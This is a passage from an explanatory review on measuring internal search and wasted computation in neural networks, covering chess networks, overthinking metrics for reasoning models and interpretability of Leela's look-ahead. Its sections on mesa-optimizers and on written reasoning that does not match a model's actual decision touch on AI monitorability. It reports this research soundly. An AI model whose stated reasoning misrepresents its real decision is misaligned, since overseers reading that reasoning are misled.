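### The cheapest network and the least computation

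A baseline for internal work must be a count of something inside the system, and for some tasks theory supplies a minimum. Sorting 16 items by comparing pairs takes at least 45 comparisons in the worst case, because the items can start in 16! different orders and each comparison can at best halve the number still possible. A program that compares every pair makes 120 comparisons, 75 more than this lower bound. Ideally, we could make the same kind of statement about a trained network, but computer scientists know no useful lower bound for most tasks, and the bounds they do have apply to one kind of operation. For example, the sorting bound doesn't apply to a program that sorts small whole numbers by counting how often each occurs, because it never compares two items.

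The smallest network that performs equally well is a more practical baseline, since researchers can train smaller and smaller networks until performance drops. However, training can fail to find a small network that would work. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained chess networks of different depths with the same number of parameters. The eight-layer network solved 79.5% of a set of puzzles, the four-layer network 40.5%, and the two-layer network 54.7%. Someone who stopped after the four-layer network would have concluded that solving half the puzzles takes more than four layers, when two are enough. Experiments like this one can show that a certain size is enough, but not that a smaller network couldn't do as well.

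Showing that nothing smaller suffices requires a proof. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) provides one for depth-first search, which follows one path through a network of points until it reaches the target or a dead end, then backs up to try another branch. The paper's transformer writes out the search one step at a time, and at each step it has to find a neighbouring point it has not yet visited.

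A layer's size here is its number of attention heads (the parts that copy information between positions) times its width times its numerical precision. This product is roughly the number of bits the layer can bring to one position. With N points and many connections, a single-layer transformer needs a size that grows as N², while two layers need only about N × log N. For 1,000 points, ignoring constant factors, that is a size of a million for one layer and ten thousand for two. The two-layer size is close to the best possible, because the network has to keep track of which points it has visited, which takes N bits.

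This is a rare case of a known baseline, but its scope is limited. The two designs have the same number of parameters and the same running time. The proof establishes only how large a network must be to carry out depth-first search, and a network that finds paths another way could need to be larger or smaller. A network's size also only limits what it can compute, so a network ten times larger than the baseline may not use most of its capacity.

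In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) prove how much depth a simplified transformer with no negative weights needs to decide which points in a graph have a path between them. With L layers, it can be perfect on all graphs whose connected points are at most 3^L steps apart, and on no wider class. The baseline for distances of up to 9 steps is therefore two layers, and a third would be excess depth.

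### Chess without run-time search

How much run-time search a task requires also depends on how much the network has already stored. Ruoss and colleagues tested how much storage can achieve in chess. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, which searches through possible continuations, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each of 15.3 billion moves, which would have taken a single machine about 8,864 days. They then trained transformers to predict these estimates from the position and the move alone.

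The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, and 2299 against other programs. Memorizing games can't explain this, because almost every game soon reaches a position that no one has played before. In a tournament between programs, the network played against AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, which normally combine a network with tree search. Each of them played both with and without search.

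| Player | Tree search at run time | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero, value network only | none | 1992 | 82.0% |
| Transformer with 270 million parameters | none | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, value network only | none | 2418 | 95.9% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations per move | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela | 400 simulations per move | 2858 | 99.6% |

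Leela's network plays almost as well without search as AlphaZero does with 400 simulations, so the amount of search needed for a rating of about 2,400 depends on the network. This comparison is rough, because the programs differ in their training and in how much of the game's history they receive as input. It is safer to compare each program with and without search. Search adds 478 points for AlphaZero and 440 for Leela, and the transformer remains 412 points below the engine it imitates, so storage replaced much of the search but not all of it.

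The program described as playing "without search" does search under this reference's definition, though only one move deep. It generates options, evaluates them and selects one by running the network once for every legal move, about 30 on average, and choosing the move with the highest predicted value. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a smaller network to name a move directly. It solved 65.7% of the puzzles, compared with 83.3% for a network of the same size that evaluated every move, but most of that difference probably arose because the network that named moves directly had less training data. A network that plays without tree search around it could still be looking ahead inside its layers.

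Training and search can trade off in a regular pattern. In Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) measured how much training and run-time computation a player needs to reach a given rating. Ten times as much training computation reduced the run-time computation needed by a factor of about 15. A player that needed 1,500 units of run-time computation would need about 100 after ten times the training, and about 7 after a hundred times. This continues until the player examines only a single position. The baseline for playing Hex at a given strength is therefore a curve of equally effective combinations of training and run-time computation.

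*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) studies a similar trade-off for language models that answer a question k times. It adds the compute used for training, 6 × parameters × training tokens, to the compute used for answering, 2 × parameters × k, and looks for the best result within a total budget. The best choice is a small model trained on far more text than the usual rules recommend, because each repeated answer from a small model takes less compute. It is therefore hard to judge whether a model uses too many or too few samples at run time without knowing how much compute went into training it.

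### Does training favour inner search?

If the same performance can come from stored rules or from search, the training process determines which of them a network ends up with. Hubinger and colleagues give two main reasons to expect search. One is the variety of situations. They imagine an environment with N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits of optimization to spend. Building a network that performs x bits of optimization at run time uses up f(x) of them, and training divides the rest among the N situations. Each situation then receives

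(P − f(x))/N + x bits

Suppose P is 1,000 bits and each bit of run-time optimization requires ten bits of training. With five kinds of situation, using all of P for stored rules gives each kind 200 bits, while using it all for search gives each 100. With 100 kinds, stored rules give each only 10 bits, while search still gives 100. Search gives more optimization per situation whenever there are more than ten kinds, because all the run-time optimization can be applied to the situation that actually occurs.

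The results of this toy model depend largely on its assumption that situations have nothing in common. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network handles new positions well, so what it learned carries over from one position to another. The model also puts no penalty on run-time computation up to some limit.

Their other reason is compression, as in the example of the single long maze, where a general solver can have a shorter description than a list of turns. The post *inner search processes are not compute efficient* argues that this confuses two kinds of simplicity, because a short program can take a long time to run. For example, one of the shortest sorting programs shuffles a list at random until it is in order, and it is also one of the slowest. People write short programs to save their own time. Gradient descent instead adjusts a computation of fixed size, which the post puts at perhaps 50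 serial steps of 100 million multiplications each. Within that limit, a better set of heuristics could have used every operation that goes to comparing options.

This seems the stronger argument for a single pass through a network, although the post acknowledges exceptions. In randomized mazes, there may be few regularities for heuristics to exploit, so search is at little disadvantage and its simplicity could make it the more likely solution. The argument also covers only processes that compare candidates, so a network could still represent a goal and steer towards it as a thermostat does. The fixed budget and the shortage of serial steps both matter much less for a model that writes out its reasoning.

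Another obstacle, according to Hubinger and colleagues, is that gradient descent improves a network by small changes, so it finds a search procedure only if partial versions already improve the score. For example, a component that generates options is of little use without one that evaluates them. Gradient descent can reach a search procedure more easily in a network that is larger or can store intermediate results.

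Experiments on graphs suggest that training data can affect whether a network learns an exact method or a shortcut. Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to tell whether two points in a random 20-point graph were connected. The networks were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind but failed nearly every time on graphs made of two separate ten-point chains, which two layers are enough to handle. They had learned to guess that two points were connected if both had many direct links to other points. Ye and colleagues traced this shortcut to training graphs with distances greater than the networks could cover. No exact method available to the networks could solve those examples, so training on them favored the shortcut. When the training graphs contained only distances the networks could cover, the networks learned the exact method.

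That method works out all the connections at once by repeatedly combining shorter paths, so it isn't search in the sense of comparing options and selecting one. The experiment shows that training can produce either a general algorithm or a heuristic, but a general algorithm need not be a search. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) likewise found that transformers learn to find paths when they have the right training data. They had more difficulty as the graphs got larger, and neither bigger models nor written intermediate steps solved this. Ma and Sojoudi prove that training can produce genuine depth-first search, with backtracking, but they too rely on carefully chosen examples. A network that can represent a search procedure won't necessarily learn one.

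Hubinger and colleagues also conjecture that neither the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem nor the one with the fewest layers is ever a mesa-optimizer. If they are right, every network that searches internally does more computation than its task requires, measured against either circuit. The same network could still be the shortest program for the task, in which case it would have no excess as measured by program length.

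## Can the depth of a system's search be read from its moves or its written reasoning?

To tell whether a system searches more than its task requires, we need to estimate how much it searches. Researchers have tried to do this without examining the network's internals. They can compare a player's moves with those that planners of different depths would make. If the system writes out its reasoning, they can also measure how much of that text comes after the system has reached the right answer.

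### Fitting planners to people's moves

The method based on moves comes from psychology. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) studied four-in-a-row, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules are simple, but the game has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions, so players benefit from thinking ahead.

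Their model of a player starts with a quick evaluation of the position. It counts patterns, such as three pieces in a row with room for a fourth, and multiplies each count by a weight. It then builds a tree of possible continuations, always extending the line that currently looks best for both players. Suppose a move looks worth 2.3, but one of the opponent's three replies leads to a position worth only 0.3. That reply is the opponent's best, so the move's value drops to 0.3 and the search may turn to another move. To reproduce human mistakes, the model adds random noise to its evaluations and sometimes omits a pattern.

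The researchers fitted the model to each person's moves by adjusting the weights, the noise, the rate of overlooking, the size of the tree and the threshold for dropping weak branches. Planning depth is the length of the best line in the fitted tree, counting both players' moves. In the first experiment, the model correctly predicted 41% of the moves left out of the fitting, far more than chance.

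When 30 people played over five sessions, their fitted depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session. They gained 90 rating points in all. The researchers attribute 36 of these to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking less. The quality of the players' evaluations did not improve. Depth also rose with experience among 1,000 users of a mobile version.

Some of the supporting evidence doesn't depend on moves alone. The fitted trees helped predict how long people took to move, and the squares the model visited resembled those people looked at. In another experiment, fitted depth rose when players had more time per move, but their play did not get stronger. According to the model, this was because they made more frequent oversights at the longest time limit.

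The fitted depths of 4 to 6 moves are higher than players' own accounts suggest. One reason is that the model stops searching at random times, so it often continues after its decision has settled. When van Opheusden and colleagues made it stop once further search was unlikely to change the decision, the estimated depth fell. The effect of expertise remained, but they could not determine from the moves how early the model should stop. This is a serious problem for measuring excess search, because search that doesn't change the move can't be detected from the moves.

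*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* compares the planning depth that best fits people's choices with the depth the task requires. People collected gems in puzzles whose minimum required depth ranged from one to eight steps, and the researchers compared their initial choices with those of planners of each depth. In every group of puzzles, the planner with the minimum required depth was most often the best fit. People therefore showed no excess planning by this measure, although it could have detected an excess only where deeper planning would have led to different choices.

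### When stored knowledge looks like search

Suppose a chess move wins a pawn at once but loses the queen three moves later. A player that judges positions by counting pieces has to look three moves ahead to reject it, but a player that recognizes the trap can reject it without looking ahead. An observer who assumes that every player judges positions by counting pieces will think the second player searches three moves deep.

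A system that searches deeply can also appear to search shallowly. Suppose a player looks three moves ahead in 100 such traps but overlooks the loss of the queen in 60 of them, and so takes the pawn 60 times. A planner that looks only one move ahead then predicts these choices better than one that looks three moves ahead.

The four-in-a-row model reduces both errors by fitting the evaluation and the rate of oversights separately from the size of the search tree. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that they could distinguish depth from the weights of the model's patterns, but they could not rule out that people use patterns the model leaves out.

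This is a bigger problem for trained networks, which can store much richer evaluations. Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, trained an image generator on up to three million chess puzzles. It receives a picture of the board and marks a move on it, without a separate program to generate and compare moves. On 10,000 new puzzles, it found the best move 56% of the time, compared with 19% for copying the move from the most similar training position. In one puzzle, it passed up a free rook and offered its queen twice to force checkmate. A planner that evaluated positions by adding up the pieces would have to look five moves ahead, counting both players' moves, to see why this works. Fitting such planners to the generator's moves could therefore suggest deep search even if the network did none. The experiments don't settle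 what it computes internally while it produces the picture.

### Estimating depth in language models

In games where both players choose at once, depth can mean how many rounds of reasoning about the other player a choice reflects. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, and a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level 1. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, fitted these levels to the choices of four language models in 144 games with two options per player. OpenAI's GPT-OSS had a fitted depth of 2.07, while people and the other three models were near 1.

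Ferraz and colleagues stress that this describes GPT-OSS's choices and does not show that its internal reasoning is deeper. Their own recordings from two versions of the model Qwen2.5, one trained to follow instructions and one not, give a reason for caution. The two versions made almost identical choices, but after the researchers accounted for the payoffs themselves, an internal signal for which option had the higher payoff helped predict choices only in the instruction-trained version.

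Many standard games also limit how much depth an observer can detect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so a level-1 player and a level-10 player both defect. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) constructs games that can distinguish the levels and uses them to estimate the depth of four language models up to level 10. A better game removes this limit, but a model could still have learned the right choice without working through the levels.

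If a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can examine the search that appears in the text. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had 27 language models play four-in-a-row. Complete reasoning was available for 14 of them, and another language model turned 9,696 of these texts into trees of the moves considered. The trees had an average maximum depth of 1.8 moves, with individual models ranging from 1.0 to 3.5. This is well below the 4 to 6 moves estimated for people, but the comparison is rough because the human estimate comes from a fitted model rather than written reasoning.

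Chen, Li and colleagues then tested which parts of the trees predicted the models' moves. A shallow rule scored each candidate move only by the position immediately after it. A full-tree rule worked backwards from the ends of the written lines, assuming that each side would choose its best move. The shallow rule predicted every model's moves better. When the two rules disagreed and one was right, the shallow rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times.

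In a further experiment, the researchers deleted parts of three models' reasoning and had the models choose their moves again. Removing the final decision and all discussion of the chosen move changed 32% to 60% of moves. Restoring only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences reduced this to 2.5% to 4.5%. Restoring the deeper analysis lowered it by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

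Much of the deeper written analysis was therefore unnecessary for choosing the same move, but considering more first moves seemed to help. Models that did so won more often, and depth predicted no further improvement once the researchers accounted for the number of first moves. The models may still have looked further ahead than the shallow rule did. A paragraph about immediate consequences may contain a conclusion from deeper analysis elsewhere, and a model can look ahead internally without writing it down.

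### Reasoning past the answer

Reasoning models write a long text, called a chain of thought, before their final answer. Researchers can measure its length even when the task has no moves. They usually count tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model produces one at a time.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, use the term "overthinking" for spending excessive computation on problems that gain little from it. Their measure of outcome efficiency is

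outcome efficiency = average over questions of (tokens up to the first correct answer / total tokens)

When asked for 2 plus 3, the model QwQ-32B-Preview wrote 13 solutions in 901 tokens. The first solution was correct and took 39 tokens, so the efficiency was 39/901, or 4.3%. Efficiency is zero if no correct answer appears. On a set of 500 harder mathematics problems, QwQ's efficiency was 52.3% and DeepSeek-R1's was 51.0%.

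Wrong answers also lower the efficiency score, so one minus the efficiency reflects errors as well as excess. A conventional model that wrote only one solution per problem scored 75.4% on the same set, which was its accuracy.

There is also good reason to continue after a correct answer, because the model gets no confirmation that the answer is correct. Among responses containing a correct answer, the first solution was correct in more than 92% of cases. Always stopping after the first solution would therefore lose up to 8% of the questions that the model eventually answered correctly.

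Later solutions might be useful if they approach the problem differently, so Chen, Xu and colleagues also counted the tokens in solutions that introduced a new method. The 13 solutions to 2 plus 3 used seven methods, and the seven solutions that introduced them took 323 tokens in total, or 35.8% of the text. This measure still counts a second check by the same method as waste, even if it could catch a mistake.

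Retraining provides stronger evidence of excess. The researchers trained QwQ on shorter versions of its own responses, after which it wrote 48.6% fewer tokens on the 500 problems while maintaining its accuracy. The original model had therefore used nearly twice as many tokens as it needed.

### The least reasoning that would do

Cutting off a model's reasoning at different points and making it answer gives a baseline for how much reasoning each question needs. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) defines the necessary reasoning as the shortest beginning of the text from which the model gives the right answer. Reasoning past that point is "verbose" overthinking if the final answer is still right and "harmful" overthinking if it is wrong.

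On one set of questions about images, the model ThinkLite-VL wrote an average of 10.9 reasoning steps and answered 65.6% correctly. Stopping at the first correct answer would have taken an average of 3.6 steps and raised accuracy to 76.7%. Ordinary early stopping shortened the reasoning of the models tested but did not reduce harmful overthinking.

Stopping at the first correct answer requires knowing which answer is correct, and that first correct answer may be a lucky guess. A model that guessed afresh among four options at each of ten points would be right at least once 94% of the time, and any wrong final answer after that would count as harmful overthinking. Caldarella and colleagues point out that harmful overthinking was more common on questions with free-form answers (24%) than on multiple-choice questions (11%). Lucky guessing alone would make it more common on multiple-choice questions,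 although it could still account for part of the total.

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, reduce the role of luck by generating 16 answers at each cut-off point. They find where the share of correct answers first reaches its maximum and calculate two quantities:

overthinking ratio = tokens after that point / total tokens

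accuracy degradation = share correct at that point − share correct after all the reasoning

Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens, its accuracy first peaks at 90% after 3,000, and it ends at 80%. Its overthinking ratio is 70%, because it wrote 7,000 of the 10,000 tokens after the peak, and its accuracy degradation is 10 percentage points. Across six models and four groups of mathematics, science and programming questions, the ratio averaged 64.3%, with averages for individual models ranging from 41.1% to 74.4%. Accuracy degradation averaged 9.03 points.

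These figures are probably still somewhat high, because choosing the highest of many noisy measurements favours points where the model did well by chance. With only four answers per point, the average ratio rises to 74.7%, and even 16 answers may not be enough to remove the bias.

The overthinking ratio uses the model's best accuracy as its reference, but the task baseline requires only the accuracy that the full reasoning achieves. Guan and colleagues also calculated the fewest tokens that could match that accuracy. Stopping each text at the ideal point would take 14.2% of the usual token budget, setting one limit per question would take 35.0%, and choosing only between full reasoning and none would take 71.4%. The excess is about 86%, 65% or 29% of the budget, depending on how flexibly the baseline can stop the reasoning. All three baselines use knowledge of the right answers that a running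 model doesn't have, and the practical stopping methods that the researchers tested did worse.

### Too much and too little

A model could avoid overthinking by never reasoning at all, so some tests combine simple questions with hard ones. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) scores a correct answer to a simple question as 1 − (thinking tokens / 1,000), with a minimum of zero. A correct answer after 154 tokens scores about 0.85. Hard questions have no such penalty. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the scores on the two parts, so a model can't make up for a very low score on one with a high score on the other.

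| Model | Simple questions, adjusted for length | Hard questions, accuracy | Combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off | 96.7 | 18.9 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking on | 14.6 | 55.5 | 23.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.3 | 57.9 | 68.3 |
| o3 | 78.6 | 65.0 | 71.1 |

OpenAI's o3 had the highest score of the 33 models tested in 2025. The test sets the baseline for a simple question at zero thinking tokens for every model. That is reasonable for large models that answer almost all of these questions correctly without thinking. But the small model Qwen3-1.7B improved from 89.0% to 93.8% with thinking turned on, so the test counts some useful reasoning as excess.

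*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) measures "underthinking" in responses with wrong final answers. It finds the first line of thought that would have led to the right answer if the model had pursued it, and calculates the share of the response's tokens that come afterwards. If that line ends after 500 tokens of a 2,000-token response, the score is 75%. Underthinking is similar to harmful overthinking, since in both cases the model was on the right track and then left it. The later text counts as too much reasoning when measuring overthinking but as too little persistence when measuring underthinking, so the token count alone doesn't show whether the model searched too much or too little.

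### Does the text match the computation?

Every token takes another forward pass, so unnecessary text adds computation, but it doesn't necessarily add search. The model may have already settled on its answer and stopped comparing options. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained probes to predict the final answer from activations, made the models answer early, and had another language model judge whether the text had revealed an answer yet.

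On general-knowledge questions, the probes and early answers were accurate from near the start, long before the text revealed the answer. On difficult science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved more gradually, which suggests that the model relied more on its written reasoning. Ending the reasoning once the probe was confident reduced token use by up to 80% on the general-knowledge questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

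However, a probe can detect an option that the model is about to mention rather than its decision. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) examined Qwen3.5-4B's activations just before it named a wrong option. Probes identified the option it was about to name 96.6% of the time, but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, little better than the 18.6% expected by chance. In a different test, with Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions, the final answer was easier to read than the next option mentioned. Boppana and colleagues' early answers are less open to this objection than their probes, because the model gives those answers itself.

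Researchers can also avoid confusing a decision with its next mention by examining activations before the model writes any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) compares activations at the end of the prompt for questions that a model goes on to answer "yes" and questions it answers "no". In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could in some cases predict, before a model wrote any reasoning, whether it would use an external tool. When they altered the activations that encoded this decision, the deliberation became longer and the decision changed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test. The written reasoning often justified the new decision instead of resisting it. The task had not changed, so the extra length did not reflect a harder problem.

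Written reasoning can also understate how much a model searches. Caldarella and colleagues found that the model could often answer immediately, so the shortest sufficient reasoning had no steps. Counting tokens then gives a baseline of zero, even if the network compares several options internally before producing its first word.

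## What look-ahead has been found inside a chess network?

A network's moves don't reveal search that has no effect on them, and written reasoning can leave out options that a network compares internally. Researchers can avoid both problems by examining the network itself if they know where to look, and in Leela Chess Zero they have a good idea where.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's policy network without its usual tree search. The network takes in a position and gives each legal move a probability in one forward pass through 15 layers, so any look-ahead has to happen inside those layers. Without search, it still has a Lichess rating above 2600. Its developers built it to win at chess rather than to demonstrate an algorithm, and trained it to predict the results of tree searches guided by an earlier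 network. Anticipating what a search would find therefore improved its training score.

The network is a transformer with a separate position for each of the 64 squares. It calculates a move's final score from the activations at only two of them, the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store information about future moves on the squares involved in those moves. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that knowing the square also helped researchers interpret another chess transformer, where some internal features were hard to understand until they checked which square each one was active on.

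### Following one line of play

In this research, a "move" is one player's turn, so the third move is the first player's second turn. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes the knight, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the third move.

Many puzzles don't need look-ahead, because the winning move looks good by itself. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept those that Leela solved but a smaller, weaker version of it did not. The weaker network had to give the winning move a probability below 5%, and the opponent's reply a probability above 70% so that the reply was nearly forced. This left 22,500 puzzles (2.5%). In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece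 there. The results are stronger for the puzzles where this happens, so they mainly describe how Leela handles sacrifices.

For activation patching, each puzzle needed a second board on which the winning move no longer worked. The researchers generated small random changes, such as adding a pawn, and kept those that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied activations from the changed board into the run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time. They measured the effect on the log odds of the winning move:

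log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability that the network assigns to the move. Patching the landing square of the third move in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. Patching the first move's landing square or the changed square also had a large effect, as expected. Patching the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 37%. In the example, the network's decision whether to move a knight to g6 therefore depends on activations at h4, where a rook might arrive two turns later.

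The opponent's move showed no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest the move may be too obvious in these puzzles.

Information on the third move's square has to reach the first move's square to influence the choice. Attention heads copy information between squares. One head in layer 12 had by far the largest effect of the network's 360 heads when patched. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, which set how much information each square takes from every other. The researchers set to zero only the weight through which the first move's landing square reads from the third move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the first move's log odds by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

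Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the third move. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads that each connect squares a knight, a bishop or a rook could move between. If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads could identify what the rook would attack from its new square. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, the researchers blocked information from leaving that move's destination square through the heads for the piece being moved. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

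Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the third move will land by comparing the activations at the first move's landing square with those at every other square. With activations from after layer 12, it was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe could not simply be solving the puzzles from the board itself.

The probe might still have predicted the third move from other information in the trained network, such as which squares are under attack. The patching and attention-head results are stronger evidence because they show that the network's choice depends on information stored at the right square.

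All of these experiments follow a single line of play. In a forum post that shares the paper's title, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner explains that a network could look ahead without searching, by following one promising line and, if it ended badly, falling back on a safe-looking move without examining where that move led. Jenner strongly suspected that Leela sometimes compares lines, but had only anecdotal evidence. Jenner also thought that Leela could search without explicitly representing the goal of winning, in which case it would not meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer. The look-ahead mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions than in the selected puzzles.

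### Further ahead, and along two lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's landing square had a strong effect when the opponent had just captured on the square the player had last moved to and the player then moved somewhere else. It had hardly any effect when the fifth move landed where the opponent had just moved, as in a simple recapture.

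The third move follows the same pattern, and the head in layer 12 carries information back from both the third and fifth moves. Cruz concludes that the network has learned mechanisms that respond to a particular arrangement of squares at whichever turn it occurs, rather than a separate rule for each depth. Other heads matter more in some positions. For example, the head in layer 12 is most important when the line ends in checkmate, while another head in the same layer is more active in other lines.

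The evidence that the network looks ahead to the seventh move, the player's fourth turn, is weak. Patching had small effects in most groups of puzzles, and a probe for that move did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. Cruz thinks the seventh move is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

To test whether Leela looks ahead along more than one line of play, Cruz selected puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and the later moves in each line at least 70%. The two lines also had to use different squares, and the main line could not end in checkmate. Only 609 of about 4 million puzzles met all the conditions.

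We can call the two lines A and B. Patching the landing square of B's first move made Leela more likely to play A. This alone is weak evidence of look-ahead, because the probabilities of all the moves add up to 1, so anything that makes B less likely raises the total probability of the other moves. But patching the landing square of B's third move also often made Leela more likely to play A. A move two turns later in one line therefore affected whether the network chose the other. The head in layer 12 seemed to process the two lines without passing information between them.

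This is the best evidence that Leela does something like search. Two options receive scores that depend on their consequences, and the network favours the one with the higher score. However, the comparison may happen only in the output step, which turns the scores of all legal moves into probabilities. A network that scored moves by rules of thumb would have the same output step. The effects were also smaller than with a single line, and each group of puzzles in the patching results contained between 36 and 111 puzzles. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

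*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also found that a newer Leela network processes candidate moves along largely parallel pathways. The researchers approximated each layer with a large set of simpler features, many of which correspond to recognizable chess ideas. They then traced which features affected the probability of each move they chose to examine.

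The same study shows that even very short look-ahead can be unreliable. In one position, White can give checkmate immediately with the queen. A search that reliably looked one move ahead would have found this move, but the network gave it a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture and 26.1% for a different queen move. Lin and colleagues traced this to features that gave too much weight to a defensive concern.

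### Look-ahead or a long pattern?

A commenter under Jenner's post argued that none of the 2024 evidence requires look-ahead. In the example with the knight, a network could learn that moving to g6 often wins when the king is in the corner, its escape square is under attack and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training it would learn the exceptions, such as a black knight that guards h4. This network would also need information about h4, so patching that square would change its move just as it would in a network that looks ahead. The difference would show in unfamiliar positions, where only a network that played the moves through could detect a defence to the checkmate that appeared in no training game.

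Jenner replied that there is no sharp boundary between narrow rules and a general algorithm. A rule about rook checkmates on h4 could extend to the whole h-file, then to every file, then to checkmates by other pieces. If it kept broadening, it would eventually become a general algorithm. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle, partly because the same attention heads are involved in many positions.

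The critic proposed a thought experiment to separate the two. Suppose a network learns both to choose moves and to predict forced checkmates, but the checkmate examples leave out one tactical idea. If the network looks ahead, it should still be able to predict checkmates that use that idea by following the moves it would choose. Jenner expected a network to pass this test if the missing idea was narrow and the two predictions shared most of the network. Jenner was much less sure if the idea was broad, such as all checkmates on the back row.

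The critic later tried a more practical test, using 1,895 composed chess problems that each had only one winning move. Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of them. Its network also estimates the chances of winning, drawing and losing, and a player who has seen a forced checkmate should be confident of winning. Leela's estimated chance of winning was only about 40% for the checkmate problems it solved and 30% for those it missed. It also found the first move more often when the checkmate was further away, whereas a player who calculates would find long checkmates harder. The critic concluded that Leela relies mostly on pattern recognition, but accepted that it might occasionally look ahead.

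Jenner responded that the problems were probably so hard that Leela often found the first move by luck, because the move looked natural, without computing why it won. The 2024 study had tried to exclude such cases by discarding puzzles that the weaker network could solve. But Jenner agreed that look-ahead might account for only a small part of Leela's strength.

Later measurements on puzzles selected much as Jenner's were partly support this reply. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Elias Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's estimated chance of winning averaged 63.0% on puzzles it solved and 21.6% on a group in which it chose the wrong move. This gap is much larger than in the critic's test, as one would expect if Leela often recognizes the win in puzzles of this kind. But in the solved puzzles, the estimate rose to 88.6% after the winning move was played, so the network evaluates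 the win better when it has one less move to foresee.

### Solutions that the network finds but doesn't play

The puzzles with the 21.6% estimate are unusual because the network favours the winning move in an earlier layer and then drops it. Sandmann and colleagues found them with the logit lens, which shows a network's provisional answer partway through. It applies the output step directly to the activations after a given layer, leaving out what the remaining layers would add. In Leela, the researchers had to keep the later layers' rescaling of the activations so that the output step received numbers in the right form.

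They played these provisional answers against one another to measure each one's strength. The table also tracks the winning move in two puzzles. The network plays the knight sacrifice required in one but not the rook sacrifice required in the other.

| Answer read after | Playing strength (rating) | Probability of the knight sacrifice | Probability of the rook sacrifice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
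| Layer 5 | 993 | 15.2% | 80.5% |
| Layer 10 | 1082 | 25.4% | 88.0% |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 28.0% | 86.9% |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 49.2% | 61.0% |
| Final layer | 2268 | 87.5% | 12.1% |

Playing strength hardly changes in the middle of the network and rises sharply near the end. But the rook sacrifice, which is clearly ahead until the last layer, ends up behind two safer-looking rook moves, which get 40.4% and 23.0%. The network estimates a 97.9% chance of winning after the sacrifice and predicts a loss after either of the other two moves.

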